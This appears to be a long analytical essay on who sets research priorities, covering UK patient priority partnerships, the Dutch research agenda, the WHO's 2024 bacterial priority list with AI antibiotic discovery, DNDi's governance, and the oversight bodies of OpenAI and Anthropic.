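Research priorities are much more likely to be studied when the people who set them also do the research. In 2015 a network of children's emergency doctors in Britain and Ireland drew up priorities by surveying its own members, without patients or families. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, large studies have since addressed most of them. Patients who set priorities have to persuade other people to act on them, but the network had the hospitals, the staff and a reason to follow its own list.

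### Twelve thousand Dutch questions

The Dutch government gave its public exercise a more official role. In 2014 it asked the Knowledge Coalition to write a research agenda meant to help steer science policy, according to de Haas in *National Research Agendas*. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, lists the coalition's members as the universities of applied sciences, the university medical centres, the Royal Academy of Sciences, two science councils, the institutes for applied research and the two largest employers' federations. The list doesn't include patients' groups or trade unions.

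The coalition, which published the agenda under its Dutch name (Kenniscoalitie, 2015), counted 11,700 questions from people and organisations. Experts reviewed the questions for validity and relevance, then grouped related ones into 140 broad questions. Juries under the Royal Academy took part, as did many researchers, who often sorted the questions around existing research communities. The coalition then linked the 140 questions through 25 "routes", each a set of related questions on a complex theme.

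Each of the 140 questions represents about 84 submissions on average, compared with about 11 in the children's cancer partnership. A question that combines 84 submissions will be very general, and whoever writes it has a lot of freedom.

Alexander Rinnooy Kan, who co-chaired the agenda, said in Neth-ER's *We give focus to Dutch research in the years to come* that the public's questions confirmed the European Union's 2009 choice of six "grand societal challenges". Dutch citizens may have shared the EU's priorities, but experts who already knew the six headings may also have sorted the questions under them. A simple test would be to ask a second group who had never seen the EU's list to sort the original questions, then compare the two sets of categories.

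The English account by NWO (2016), the Dutch research council, calls it a "binding agenda", which can make it sound like more of a commitment than it was. The Dutch word *verbindende* can mean binding, but "connecting" is the better translation here because the coalition explains that the agenda connects parties and themes.

The government put NWO in charge of carrying out the Dutch agenda in 2018. Research Professional News' *The Dutch Research Agenda incorporates thousands of questions submitted by the public* gives the agenda's budget as €130 million a year, or about €930,000 for each of the 140 questions if spread evenly. No James Lind Alliance partnership comes with a budget like this, so the Dutch agenda is better placed to get its questions studied once the list is finished.

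*From Vision for Science to Dutch National Research Agenda in 365 days*, the organisers' own account, covers the consultation and the clustering, and includes a section on links with existing research agendas. Those links matter when judging the results, because if a university was already studying water management and the agenda now funds more of it under a question that 84 citizens helped to inspire, the public may have changed very little. A good evaluation would trace a sample of funded projects back to the original submissions, check whether the people who wrote those submissions recognise their questions in the projects, and compare the projects with the same researchers' work before 2015.

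### Who could capture the process?

People who take part in these exercises differ from the people they are meant to speak for. In the children's cancer surveys, most respondents were white, and men and boys were under-represented. No family doctors or other primary care staff answered the first survey, although they are often the first to see a child with symptoms. Technopolis Group also reports concerns about bias in the Dutch questions. Organisations could also submit questions there, so a well-organised lobby could have sent in hundreds.

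The British system counts each group's votes separately, which protects small groups but also makes their rankings easier to manipulate. The 27 patients and survivors could cast at most 405 votes, or about four per question. A dozen coordinated votes would therefore probably have put a question in the survivors' top ten, and so into the final workshop. A drug company that wanted to promote a question would need to recruit only a few voters. Nothing suggests that anyone tried this, and the workshop participants would still have had to agree.

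Professionals have more say over the wording than the term "partnership" suggests. The James Lind Alliance describes a steering group that represents patients, carers and clinicians equally, but in the children's cancer partnership, professionals outnumbered patients and parents 16 to six on the steering group and 15 to ten at the final workshop. The parents and the survivor had some control because they reviewed the questions to make them easier to understand. In *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020) argue from interviews that uncertainties about the process may influence which priorities emerge.

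A question's meaning can change again once researchers take it over. A partnership on young people's mental health asked how parenting styles affect the results of treatment. Its leader told Staley and colleagues that funders had misread this as a question about parents who are mentally ill. Many partnerships held workshops to turn their priorities into research projects, but few invited patients or carers.

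The steering group can also drop a question by ruling it out of scope. It removed "Why does paediatric cancer research receive so very little funding?" because it judged that research couldn't answer the question, though a political scientist might argue that it could. The question challenges funders, and it would have been awkward for a partnership that needed their support. The steering group published its reason for removing the question and planned to raise the subject in a separate commentary, which suggests that it wasn't trying to hide anything.

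None of this amounts to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because no one has shown that a narrow group diverted either agenda on purpose. The British ban on commercial funding also removes one obvious route to capture. The employers' federations in the Dutch coalition had a motive to favour commercially useful research, but that doesn't show that they diverted the agenda.

Capture is harder to judge when a disease is contested. The partnership on Lyme disease couldn't recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group, because doctors and patients disagree about the chronic form of the illness. Some clinical researchers seemed to think that the exercise shouldn't happen at all. A doctor might say that a patients' organisation had taken over the agenda, while a patient might say that doctors had refused to share it. Neither side captured any research, because the exercise didn't shift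 any funding. Seven years later, nobody in Britain had studied its priorities.

The larger weakness is that funders can ignore the finished list. Funders told Staley and colleagues that a top ten is one of many influences on their decisions, alongside their own remit, government policy and the views of review panels. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) continuously invites applications for studies of the alliance's priorities, as Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* describes, but researchers choose whether to apply. Some of Staley and colleagues' interviewees also worried about researchers fitting a favourite project into a broad priority. Funders who turn down a partnership's questions needn't explain why, although the partnership itself gives its reasons in public, as Daniels and Sabin would want.

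It would help if each funder in a partnership agreed in advance to publish, within a year, which of the ten questions it will support, which it won't, and why. This wouldn't force a charity to pay for a hopeless study, but the children would at least find out why nobody had taken up their question about hospitals.

### Can patients judge promising science?

Critics of these exercises object, as Polanyi would have, that patients can't see which science is about to succeed. A university researcher who had led a partnership told Staley and colleagues that some basic science questions "were never going to be brought up" in such a partnership, though they could be key to medical progress. A parent in 1990 could have asked for kinder cancer treatment, but probably not for research on the protein that made it possible. In the Netherlands, some academics also wanted the academic community to do more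 of the steering, though they called for deeper and more permanent discussions with other groups.

The objection is strong against funding only what is on the lists, but none of the charities in Staley and colleagues' study did that. Basic science is also not being neglected in children's cancer, where three-quarters of the studies were pre-clinical.

Patients also have knowledge that scientists lack. The NIHR once responded to a partnership on childhood disability by asking for a survey of how the health service manages continence problems. Parents working with the researchers pointed out that such a survey would miss everything families do at home. The researchers added this to their proposal, and two of the parents became co-investigators on the funded study.

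The most useful reply is to separate how much an answer would matter from how likely scientists are to find one. Kitcher gave the first judgement to informed representatives of the public and the second to experts. The alliance's workshops mix patients and professionals but produce one ranking, so a question could miss the top ten because people thought it unimportant or because a doctor told them it was hopeless. Two separate scores would show which reason applied. A funder could then see, for example, that families rated hospital life 9 out of 10 for importance, and that researchers rated it 8 for feasibility but hadn't applied for funding to study it.

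### What people in seven countries want from AI rules

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Its questions covered the regulation of AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, but not what AI should research. The results are therefore weak evidence about research priorities, though they bear on whom people trust to make decisions about AI.

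Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals that put safety first did better than those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. The preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. People in Brazil slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves.

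This is some evidence that the public wouldn't leave an AI company to set its own rules. It doesn't show that people want a vote on which diseases a discovery system studies. Someone who wants strict rules for police software might still be happy to let chemists decide what to research in chemistry.

People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly and government control more strongly than everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg set quotas for age, gender and education so that their sample would resemble each country's population. A public consultation with an open call for questions has no such quotas, so if it attracts mostly professionals, its results may differ from the views of the public as a whole.

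### If AI sorted the questions

Sorting the questions is slow. The children's cancer partnership took three years instead of the planned two, partly because of the pandemic, and one researcher spent about five months of that on the evidence searches. Partnerships often run out of money and energy just as they need to start persuading funders. An AI system that could group 1,299 questions in an afternoon and search every published study overnight would give people more time to persuade funders or to reach the family doctors who never replied.

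An AI that grouped the submissions would also gain much of the power that the steering group and the Dutch experts had. Even the number of groups, which looks like a technical setting, can determine whether a question survives. Suppose a lung programme receives 12,000 submissions, including "Could my father's old heart tablets slow the scarring from stone dust?" If the organisers ask for 1,200 groups of about ten submissions each, the AI might produce a question on old drugs for silicosis. If they ask for 120 groups, it will probably fold the submission into "How can we improve treatment for scarred lungs?" A company with a new patented drug for another lung disease could then claim to be answering the stone-cutters' question.

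People also make mistakes in this kind of work. When two members of Bish's team independently matched a random fifth of the grants to the 23 questions, they agreed on 88%, then discussed the rest. AI might do as well or better, but if 200 partnerships used the same model, any consistent error, such as treating questions about hospital food as complaints, would affect all 200 lists.

King thinks people are still better than AI at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. That is a reason to leave the ranking to people, but merging questions is still risky because nobody can rank a question that has already been merged into a broader one. The evidence check carries a similar risk, since a system could wrongly classify a question as answered and remove it before any patient had seen it. In the children's cancer partnership, the check removed only seven of 108 questions,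 and the steering group discussed them all.

AI could also make the merging easier to check. Organisers could send each person the broader question that includes theirs and ask whether it covers what they meant, which would have been far too much work for 11,700 submissions in 2015. They could sort the submissions with two different models and have patients and clinicians review every question the models placed differently. They could publish each original submission, with names removed, beside the question it was merged into, so that a funder who reads about "scarred lungs" can see that someone had asked about stone dust.

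Checking who sent the questions would be harder. A company or campaign group could use AI to write thousands of different submissions from imaginary patients, and software that measures importance by counting similar questions would put that group's concern near the top. Organisers could reduce the risk by recruiting people through clinics and patients' groups, or by drawing a random sample of the population, but both would cost more than an open website and exclude some people with good questions.

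## The WHO's list of priority pathogens and the AI search for antibiotics

The WHO relied mainly on a formula to rank the bacteria that most need new antibiotics, whereas the British partnerships chose their top tens by discussion and voting. It published its first list in 2017 and a revised one in 2024, to guide the companies, funders and laboratories that develop antibacterial drugs. *The WHO Bacterial Priority Pathogens List 2024* (Sati, Carrara and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that antibiotic resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. The WHO owns no discovery systems and can't tell anyone what to research, but several teams have used AI to look for drugs against bacteria on the list.

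### How the WHO made its ranking

Each entry pairs a bacterium with an antibiotic, or a family of antibiotics, that it resists. The WHO and its advisers ranked 24 pairs in five steps:

1. Advisers: the WHO invited applications in 2021, received 120 and chose 23 experts from all six of its regions.
2. Candidates and criteria: the advisers dropped five pairs from the 2017 list, added four, and helped cut the criteria from ten to eight.
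3. Ratings: researchers rated each pair on the eight criteria from published evidence, and the advisers settled the ratings that required judgement.
4. Weights: the WHO surveyed a wider group of experts to find out how much each criterion should count.
5. Ranking: software calculated a total score for each pair. The WHO called roughly the top quarter "critical", the middle half "high" and the bottom quarter "medium".

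In its report on the list, the WHO (2024) published the weights. On some criteria, a low rating raises a bacterium's priority:

| Criterion | Weight | What raises the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Treatability | 20% | Few good treatments |
| Mortality | 15% | A high share of patients die |
| Trend | 12% | Resistance is rising in several regions |
| Preventability | 12% | Hygiene, vaccines and similar measures work poorly |
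| Incidence | 11% | Many cases |
| Non-fatal burden | 11% | Much illness and disability |
| Transmissibility | 11% | It spreads easily between people, or between people and animals, food or the environment |
| Pipeline | 8% | Few promising drugs in development |

The evidence behind the ratings was uneven. The researchers estimated trends from 19.3 million bacterial samples in 137 countries. They found 92 recent systematic reviews on deaths, but none covered typhoid, gonorrhoea or the diarrhoeal bacterium *Shigella*, so they used older estimates for these.

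The WHO set the weights by asking experts to choose between imaginary bacteria. In one question, the first bacterium killed 11–20% of patients and new drugs against it were possible. The second killed more than 30%, but new drugs were likely. The expert could pick either or call them equal, and software calculated the weights from many such choices. Of the 100 experts invited, 79 took part, answering a median of 43 questions.

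Because the survey didn't name the bacteria, experts couldn't just vote for the one they studied, though they could still favour the criteria on which it looks worst. The survey also repeated two questions to check for consistency. Only 63% of the experts answered both consistently, and 14% answered neither consistently. Leaving out the least consistent experts didn't significantly change the ranking.

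### When two bacteria change places

In simplified form, a bacterium's total score is the sum of weight times score:

- S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈

Here each w is the weight of a criterion, s is the bacterium's score on it, and the weights add up to 1. Other rankings use the same weighted sum. *Prioritizing Zoonoses* describes a Belgian exercise from 2009 in which seven risk managers set the weights for ranking 51 infections that people catch from animals through food or water.

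Suppose that bacterium A kills many of its patients although several drugs work against it, and that bacterium B kills fewer but resists almost everything. They score the same on the other six criteria:

| | Mortality | Lack of treatments | Each of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium A | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Bacterium B | 4 | 9 | 5 |

If mortality counts for 25%, treatability for 10% and the other criteria for 65%, A scores 2.25 + 0.30 + 3.25 = 5.80 and B scores 1.00 + 0.90 + 3.25 = 5.15. Under the WHO's weights of 15% for mortality and 20% for treatability, A falls to 5.20 and B rises to 5.65, so B ranks first although neither disease has changed.

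Treatability also strongly affects the real ranking. MRSA, a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists the drug meticillin, causes a heavy burden of disease worldwide but scored only 59%, which put it in the high-priority group. Sati and colleagues attribute this to its rating as highly treatable. A form of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* that resists carbapenems, a family of last-resort antibiotics, ranked first with 84%. It kills more than 30% of patients, and few new drugs against it are in development.

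### Whose judgement counted

When a drug fails, a doctor in a poor district may have none of the alternatives that a microbiologist in Geneva might have. It therefore matters that 58% of the experts who answered the survey worked in high-income countries and only 19% in low-income or lower-middle-income ones. Experts from the poorer countries gave less weight than the whole group to treatability (17% against 21%) and more to the number of cases (14% against 11%).

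Sati and colleagues recalculated the ranking for each group of experts and found no substantial change. In the invented example, if mortality and treatability each get 17%, as the experts from poorer countries chose, A scores 5.34 and B scores 5.51, so B still comes first. Different weights change the order only when two bacteria have similar scores or the weights differ greatly.

The 23 advisers had influence beyond the survey. They chose the bacteria, helped define the criteria and settled the ratings that needed judgement, and they were also among the 100 people invited to set the weights through the survey. The survey participants were clinicians, microbiologists and specialists in fields such as public health, so patients did not get the vote that the British partnerships gave them.

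The WHO required its advisers to declare their interests, searched the internet for anything they had left out and repeated the check every six months. It excluded one adviser who never completed the declaration. It concluded that no adviser had a financial, commercial or intellectual interest related to the list. The conclusion about intellectual interests is hard to believe, because someone who has studied one bacterium for 20 years has a lot to gain if it ranks highly. The survey probably protects against this bias better than the declarations do, because it didn't name the bacteria.

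The WHO's advisers disagreed openly about how to assess tuberculosis. The WHO had planned to assess drug-resistant tuberculosis separately, because its criteria suited short infections and tuberculosis patients need several drugs for at least six months. Staff from the WHO's tuberculosis programme wrote much of that separate assessment. The advisers later asked for the disease to be scored on the same criteria as the others, which required adapting several of the criteria, and not all of the advisers accepted the method or the ratings. The WHO put tuberculosis in the critical group based on both assessments. That placement may well be right, but it was not decided by the formula alone, and a department with a stake in the result supplied much of the evidence.

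Labmate Online's *WHO’s 2024 list of priority bacterial pathogens confirmed as a strong roadmap* (2026) reports on an article in *Science in One Health* that praised the evidence behind the list but found its focus on human health too narrow. Only one of the eight criteria, transmissibility, takes animals into account, although farmers' use of antibiotics is the main source of resistance in some *Salmonella*.

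By Daniels and Sabin's standard, the WHO does very well at making its reasons public, since anyone can look up why MRSA isn't in the critical group. It does less well on appeals, because a doctor who thinks a rating is wrong can write to the WHO but may have to wait for the next edition. Seven years passed between the first two editions.

### From halicin to generated molecules

The best-known early success of AI in this field is halicin, which researchers announced in 2020. *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry* describes how James Collins and colleagues trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules to predict which ones stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They then ran it on more than 107 million others and tested top-ranked molecules that looked unlike known antibiotics and showed no apparent toxicity. Halicin, a compound that blocks a human enzyme, strongly inhibited *E. coli*.

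Abaucin followed in 2023. Its discoverers aimed their model at *Acinetobacter baumannii*, which causes severe hospital infections. The WHO had listed the carbapenem-resistant form of the bacterium as a critical priority in 2017.

Both searches covered molecules that chemists had already described. Generative models propose new ones, and in 2025 Krishnan and colleagues used them to design antibiotics. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, they screened more than 45 million chemical fragments and generated over 36 million molecules. Of the 24 compounds they tested, seven showed selective antibacterial activity. One of them, NG1, killed drug-resistant gonorrhoea bacteria and reduced infection in mice. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization*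 reports that generated compounds have also worked against *S. aureus*.

That review warns that generative models often propose molecules that score well but nobody can make. *SyntheMol-RL*, one of the 2026 results, describes a system that deals with this by choosing only from 46 billion compounds that chemists could make fairly easily. The team used it to design molecules that would kill *S. aureus* and dissolve in water. They made 79 of its designs. Thirteen were potent in the laboratory, and seven of those differed enough from known antibiotics to count as novel. One, synthecin, worked against MRSA in infected wounds in mice.

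Other teams generate peptides, short chains of amino acids. *Combating Antibacterial Resistance* describes a model that generated 104 new ones. The researchers tested three, and one, P076, was strongly active against drug-resistant *A. baumannii* and reduced the number of bacteria in mice.

| Search | Bacterium (WHO group for resistant forms) | What the team optimised | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|
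| Halicin | *E. coli* (critical) | Predicted growth inhibition, then novelty and low toxicity | Halicin was potent |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Gonorrhoea and *S. aureus* (both high) | Predicted activity and low toxicity to human cells | 7 of 24 active |
| SAGA | *E. coli* (critical) | Potency, low toxicity and novelty, with more objectives added later | 4 of 28 strongly active with a helper compound |
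| SyntheMol-RL | *S. aureus* (high) | Predicted activity and solubility | 13 of 79 potent |
| P076 | *A. baumannii* (critical) | Predicted activity | 3 of 3 active, one of them strongly against *A. baumannii* |

These success rates are high compared with those of an ordinary screen. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) notes that only about 1% of screened compounds are active, compared with about 16% of the SyntheMol-RL designs. The comparison is rough because each team decides what counts as active. A compound that cures mice is also still far from being a medicine. When the WHO scores the pipeline for each bacterium, it gives no points until a drug reaches human trials, so none of these mouse results would count.

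### Did the teams follow the list?

In every one of these projects the scientists chose the bacterium, and the WHO could at most persuade them. Du and colleagues' paper on SAGA cites the WHO's 2024 ranking, which is a sign that the WHO had some influence. But scientists can also cite a ranking to support a choice they have already made. British researchers did this with patients' top-ten lists, and a biologist who likes working with *E. coli* could do it with the WHO's list.

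Developers may instead choose pathogens for convenience. A team led by Wong released a public dataset of 39,312 compounds tested against *S. aureus*, and the LeJEPA paper calls the dataset a benchmark. A developer can try a new model on *S. aureus* immediately, but may have to pay for a laboratory screen before trying it on *Shigella*. *Agentic Discovery of Non-Canonical Antimicrobial Peptides with AMPGAN v3* (2026), which describes AI agents that design peptides, also cites convenience, saying that peptides suit this kind of design because large databases exist and the tests are cheap.

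Convenient targets also tend to matter in rich countries. The WHO cites a finding that *S. aureus* and *E. coli* account for about half of the deaths from resistance in high-income countries. Typhoid and *Shigella* mostly harm people without clean water. Both scored at least 70%, well above MRSA, but none of the teams in the table targeted them. Five projects are too few to prove neglect, and *E. coli* also kills many people in poor countries, but the pattern is worth checking with a fuller count of projects.

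Counting AI projects on each pathogen after the WHO's 2024 revision could help show whether the list guides research. The WHO moved *Shigella* up from medium to high priority and carbapenem-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* down from critical to high, the latter partly because resistance had fallen in at least one region. If the list guides AI research, the number of projects on *Shigella* should grow faster over the next few years than the number on *P. aeruginosa*. If both grow at the same rate, scientists are probably choosing pathogens for other reasons.

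In its report, the WHO calls the first list "instrumental" in guiding investment, and regulators have approved at least 13 new antibiotics against priority bacteria since 2017. But developing a drug takes many years, so companies probably began work on most of the 13 before the list existed.

### A drug that works and loses money

Even scientists who follow the list need someone to pay for trials. The AMPGAN paper says companies have brought only five new classes of antibiotic to market since 2000, and attributes the slump to high development costs and low returns. Patients take most antibiotics for a short time, and doctors should hold a new one in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, which reduces what its maker earns.

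AI lowers the cost of discovering an antibiotic but does little to lower the cost of testing it or to raise what it earns. Suppose that finding an antibiotic costs $50 million, testing it in patients costs $300 million and it earns $200 million. The company loses $150 million. If AI cuts the cost of discovery to $10 million, the company still loses $110 million. A drug for a chronic disease might cost the same $310 million and earn $1 billion, for a profit of $690 million. A company that owns a discovery system therefore has good reason to use it on the chronic disease, even if it agrees with everything in the WHO's report.

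Governments could change this calculation. Sati and colleagues recommend grants and subsidies that lower research costs, and rewards for companies that succeed, such as a payment when a new antibiotic reaches the market. In the example, a $150 million reward would turn the $110 million loss into a $40 million profit. The government would have to decide which antibiotics qualify, and a published ranking would give it a defensible way to do so. Companies would then have much more reason to lobby over the ranking's weights.

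Public money is still scarce. The WHO reports that the world spends about $0.9 billion a year on research into new tuberculosis tests, drugs and vaccines, less than half the global target, and says the situation is even more challenging for other bacteria on the list.

### Describing the drug before anyone finds it

Since 2003, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit foundation in Switzerland, has developed treatments for diseases that companies neglect, mostly tropical ones such as sleeping sickness and Chagas disease. It does this with public and private partners. Its founding director, Bernard Pécoul, also oversaw the creation of a partnership to develop new antibiotics, according to H20 Annual Summit's *Dr Bernard Pécoul*.

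DNDi starts from a target product profile, a description of the treatment it wants for a disease. DNDi's *Selecting for success in the field* explains that the profile specifies the disease, the patients who will take the drug and where they live, and how well the drug must work. Staff use the profile to decide which projects to start, continue or stop.

A profile sets requirements that a ranking of bacteria leaves out. Suppose a profile calls for a typhoid drug that children can swallow, that keeps for a month without refrigeration and that costs less than $5 a course. An AI system finds two molecules. One kills the bacterium at a tenth of the other's dose but has to be injected, while the other works as a syrup. A system that maximises potency will rank the injectable drug first, but one that applies the profile will reject it. The teams in the table optimised for activity, toxicity, novelty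 and solubility. These are sensible first steps, but a compound could score well on all four and still be useless in a village clinic.

In Health Policy Watch's *Eight New Treatments For World’s Most Neglected Diseases*, Pécoul similarly said that thinking about access and affordability from the beginning influences the choice of partners and drug candidates.

DNDi consults widely before it decides which diseases to work on. Its plan for 2015–2023 took 24 months to develop and involved its founding partners, governments and experts in global health, according to Medical Xpress (2015). The plan let DNDi take on new diseases such as hepatitis C, which had effective drugs that millions of patients couldn't afford. The board approved the plan in June 2015 and also approves the selection of projects.

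By its 15th year, DNDi had delivered eight new treatments. Few of the public exercises in Britain and the Netherlands have comparable results, probably because DNDi controls money and projects as well as a list of priorities. As with the Gates Foundation, though, these successes don't show that DNDi chose the right diseases.

### Who sits on the board, and who pays

DNDi's *Our governance* describes a board with six members nominated by the founding partners, one patient advocate and up to eight others whom the board appoints for their skills. Members can serve up to three four-year terms, according to DNDi's (2025) terms of reference for the patient's seat. DNDi has written similar terms of reference for a member from the private sector.

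In 2016, DNDi listed board members from medical research bodies in India, Brazil and Kenya, the Institut Pasteur in France, Malaysia's health ministry and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. One member worked for a grant-making foundation, and another had formerly worked for the drug company Merck. The two patient representatives came from a medical college in Bangladesh and from Zambart, a health organisation in Zambia, so they may have spoken on behalf of patients more than from their own experience of the diseases.

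A single company or government would find it hard to capture this board, because its members come from countries and professions with different interests, and several of the institutions serve places where neglected diseases are common. But new members need the existing board's approval. If the board fills all 15 seats, the eight members it picked can outvote the six founders' nominees and the patient advocate. A like-minded group could then keep choosing people who agree with it, and patients would have no way to remove them.

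Donors can also influence DNDi without holding a seat. DNDi has long known this, and its business plan for 2011–2018 includes "diversified and sustained" finance as a heading (DNDi, 2011). But having many donors protects it only partly. Suppose 20 donors give $100 million a year and tie $80 million of it to diseases they name. The board then decides freely about only $20 million, even if no donor gives more than a tenth of the total. If one donor gave half the money without conditions, the board would have more day-to-day freedom but would lose more money if that donor left.

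The WHO also depended on donors for its 2024 list, which Austria, Germany, Saudi Arabia and the European Commission funded. Sati and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the study or the writing, and anyone who doubts this can check the published ratings and recalculate the ranking. DNDi could allow similar scrutiny by publishing, for each disease, how much money donors had earmarked for it, which projects the board rejected and which part of the target product profile each one failed to meet.

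## The boards and trusts that oversee AI companies

DNDi's board approves the organization's projects, so anyone who objects to one knows whom to question. OpenAI and Anthropic also have bodies above management that are supposed to hold them to a public purpose. A foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. Both companies are trying to automate AI research, so it matters whether either body has a say in what the AI works on.

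Oversight is independent if the people under review don't appoint, pay or dismiss the reviewers at will, and if the reviewers have access to information and some power to act. The Foundation and the trust each meet part of this standard.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

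OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but changed its plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, intervened. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case, those are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

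She and Bonta attached conditions, which the California Attorney General (2025) set out in a memorandum with OpenAI. The main ones are:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares that carry a vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
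- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff meet Bonta's office every quarter.

None of the conditions makes anyone responsible for reviewing research goals. The rule against considering shareholders' money also applies only to safety and security. Suppose the company can use a month of computing either for studying old drugs as treatments for silicosis or for improving a coding product. Unless someone shows that the choice is a safety or security matter, the directors may consider the coding product's revenue.

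In principle, the Foundation could change any company policy, including the research agenda, by replacing the company's directors. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. A majority is six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine directors to join them in overruling the company on a research goal, which those directors would have overseen.

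### What the Foundation chooses to fund

The Foundation does set research priorities for its own grants. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience" (preparing society to withstand and recover from harm involving AI). Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, up from about $7.6 million in 2024. Its health programme covers Alzheimer's disease, public health datasets and diseases that are often fatal. Its other areas of spending are AI resilience, jobs and the economy, and community organisations. A commission that includes the labour activist Dolores Huerta advises on its giving.

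Grants on this scale could make the Foundation as important in some fields as the Gates Foundation became in malaria. But the grants don't affect what the company studies with its own models.

The Foundation's stake in the company also gives it a reason to want the company's research to be profitable. If a cautious decision lowered the company's value by 1%, the loss would be $5 billion at the $500 billion valuation that the 2025 stake implies. The Foundation's share would be $1.3 billion, more than the minimum it planned to give away in 2026. A director could sincerely argue that a more profitable research agenda would pay for more cures.

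That argument would be stronger if the Foundation spent faster. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, puts the value of the stake at close to $200 billion by September. If the Foundation had to spend 5% of that each year, as American private foundations must, it would give away about $10 billion a year.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic says that this legal form doesn't make directors directly accountable to the public. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees hold one special share. The share lets them elect directors, but it pays nothing and they can't sell it.

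The trust was meant to gain power in stages. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. By early October 2026 they had the right to fill four of seven seats. However, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that one of the four was empty and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, Amodei would have decided the matter.

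In the autumn Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, and its filings describe a new arrangement for the seven seats:

1. The trust elects three directors on its own.
2. Ordinary shareholders and the founders elect three more. The seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes, so they can outvote everyone else.
3. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee of the board must consent to the appointment or removal. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the founders will probably control this committee.

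Each founder has one vote on how to use the 50.1%, so if they decide by simple majority, four people can choose three directors. The seventh seat determines whether the trust has a majority. Because the trust can elect most of the board, the Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. The trust's power over the board thus helps give a founder a say in who fills the seventh seat.

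The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, with no outside vote. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public. In early October, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that would let shareholders override the trust, but presumed that the private agreement let a large majority dissolve it. Three weeks later, after reading the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. He expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave, when control would pass to the trust.

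Even then, the trustees couldn't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors who were willing to do it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that the trust doesn't manage daily operations, which include most decisions about research.

Anthropic describes the trust's job as selecting directors and advising the company's leaders on how to maximise the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. The advisory role could extend to research goals, because a trustee could reasonably take "benefits" to include the choice of diseases that Claude works on. However, the leaders could ignore the advice.

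### The two bodies compared

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks its members | Its existing directors | Its existing trustees |
| Directors it appoints | All of the company's | Three of seven alone, and a fourth with a board committee's consent |
| Money of its own | A stake in the company worth well over $100 billion | A share that pays nothing |
| Access to information | The safety chair receives what the company's directors regularly receive | Unclear, because the trust agreement is private |
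| Power to stop work | The safety committee can halt a release | None directly, though it can replace directors |
| Duty to publish | The company must report on its mission every year | None for the trust |
| Say over research goals | Over its own grants only | Advice on how to maximise the benefits of AI |

The Foundation has the stronger legal powers, but most of its directors would be reviewing themselves. Anthropic's trustees are more detached, since they neither gain nor lose when the company's value changes. However, they have no research budget comparable to the Foundation's, so they can't pay others to study a question that Anthropic turns down.

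### Who directs the automated researchers

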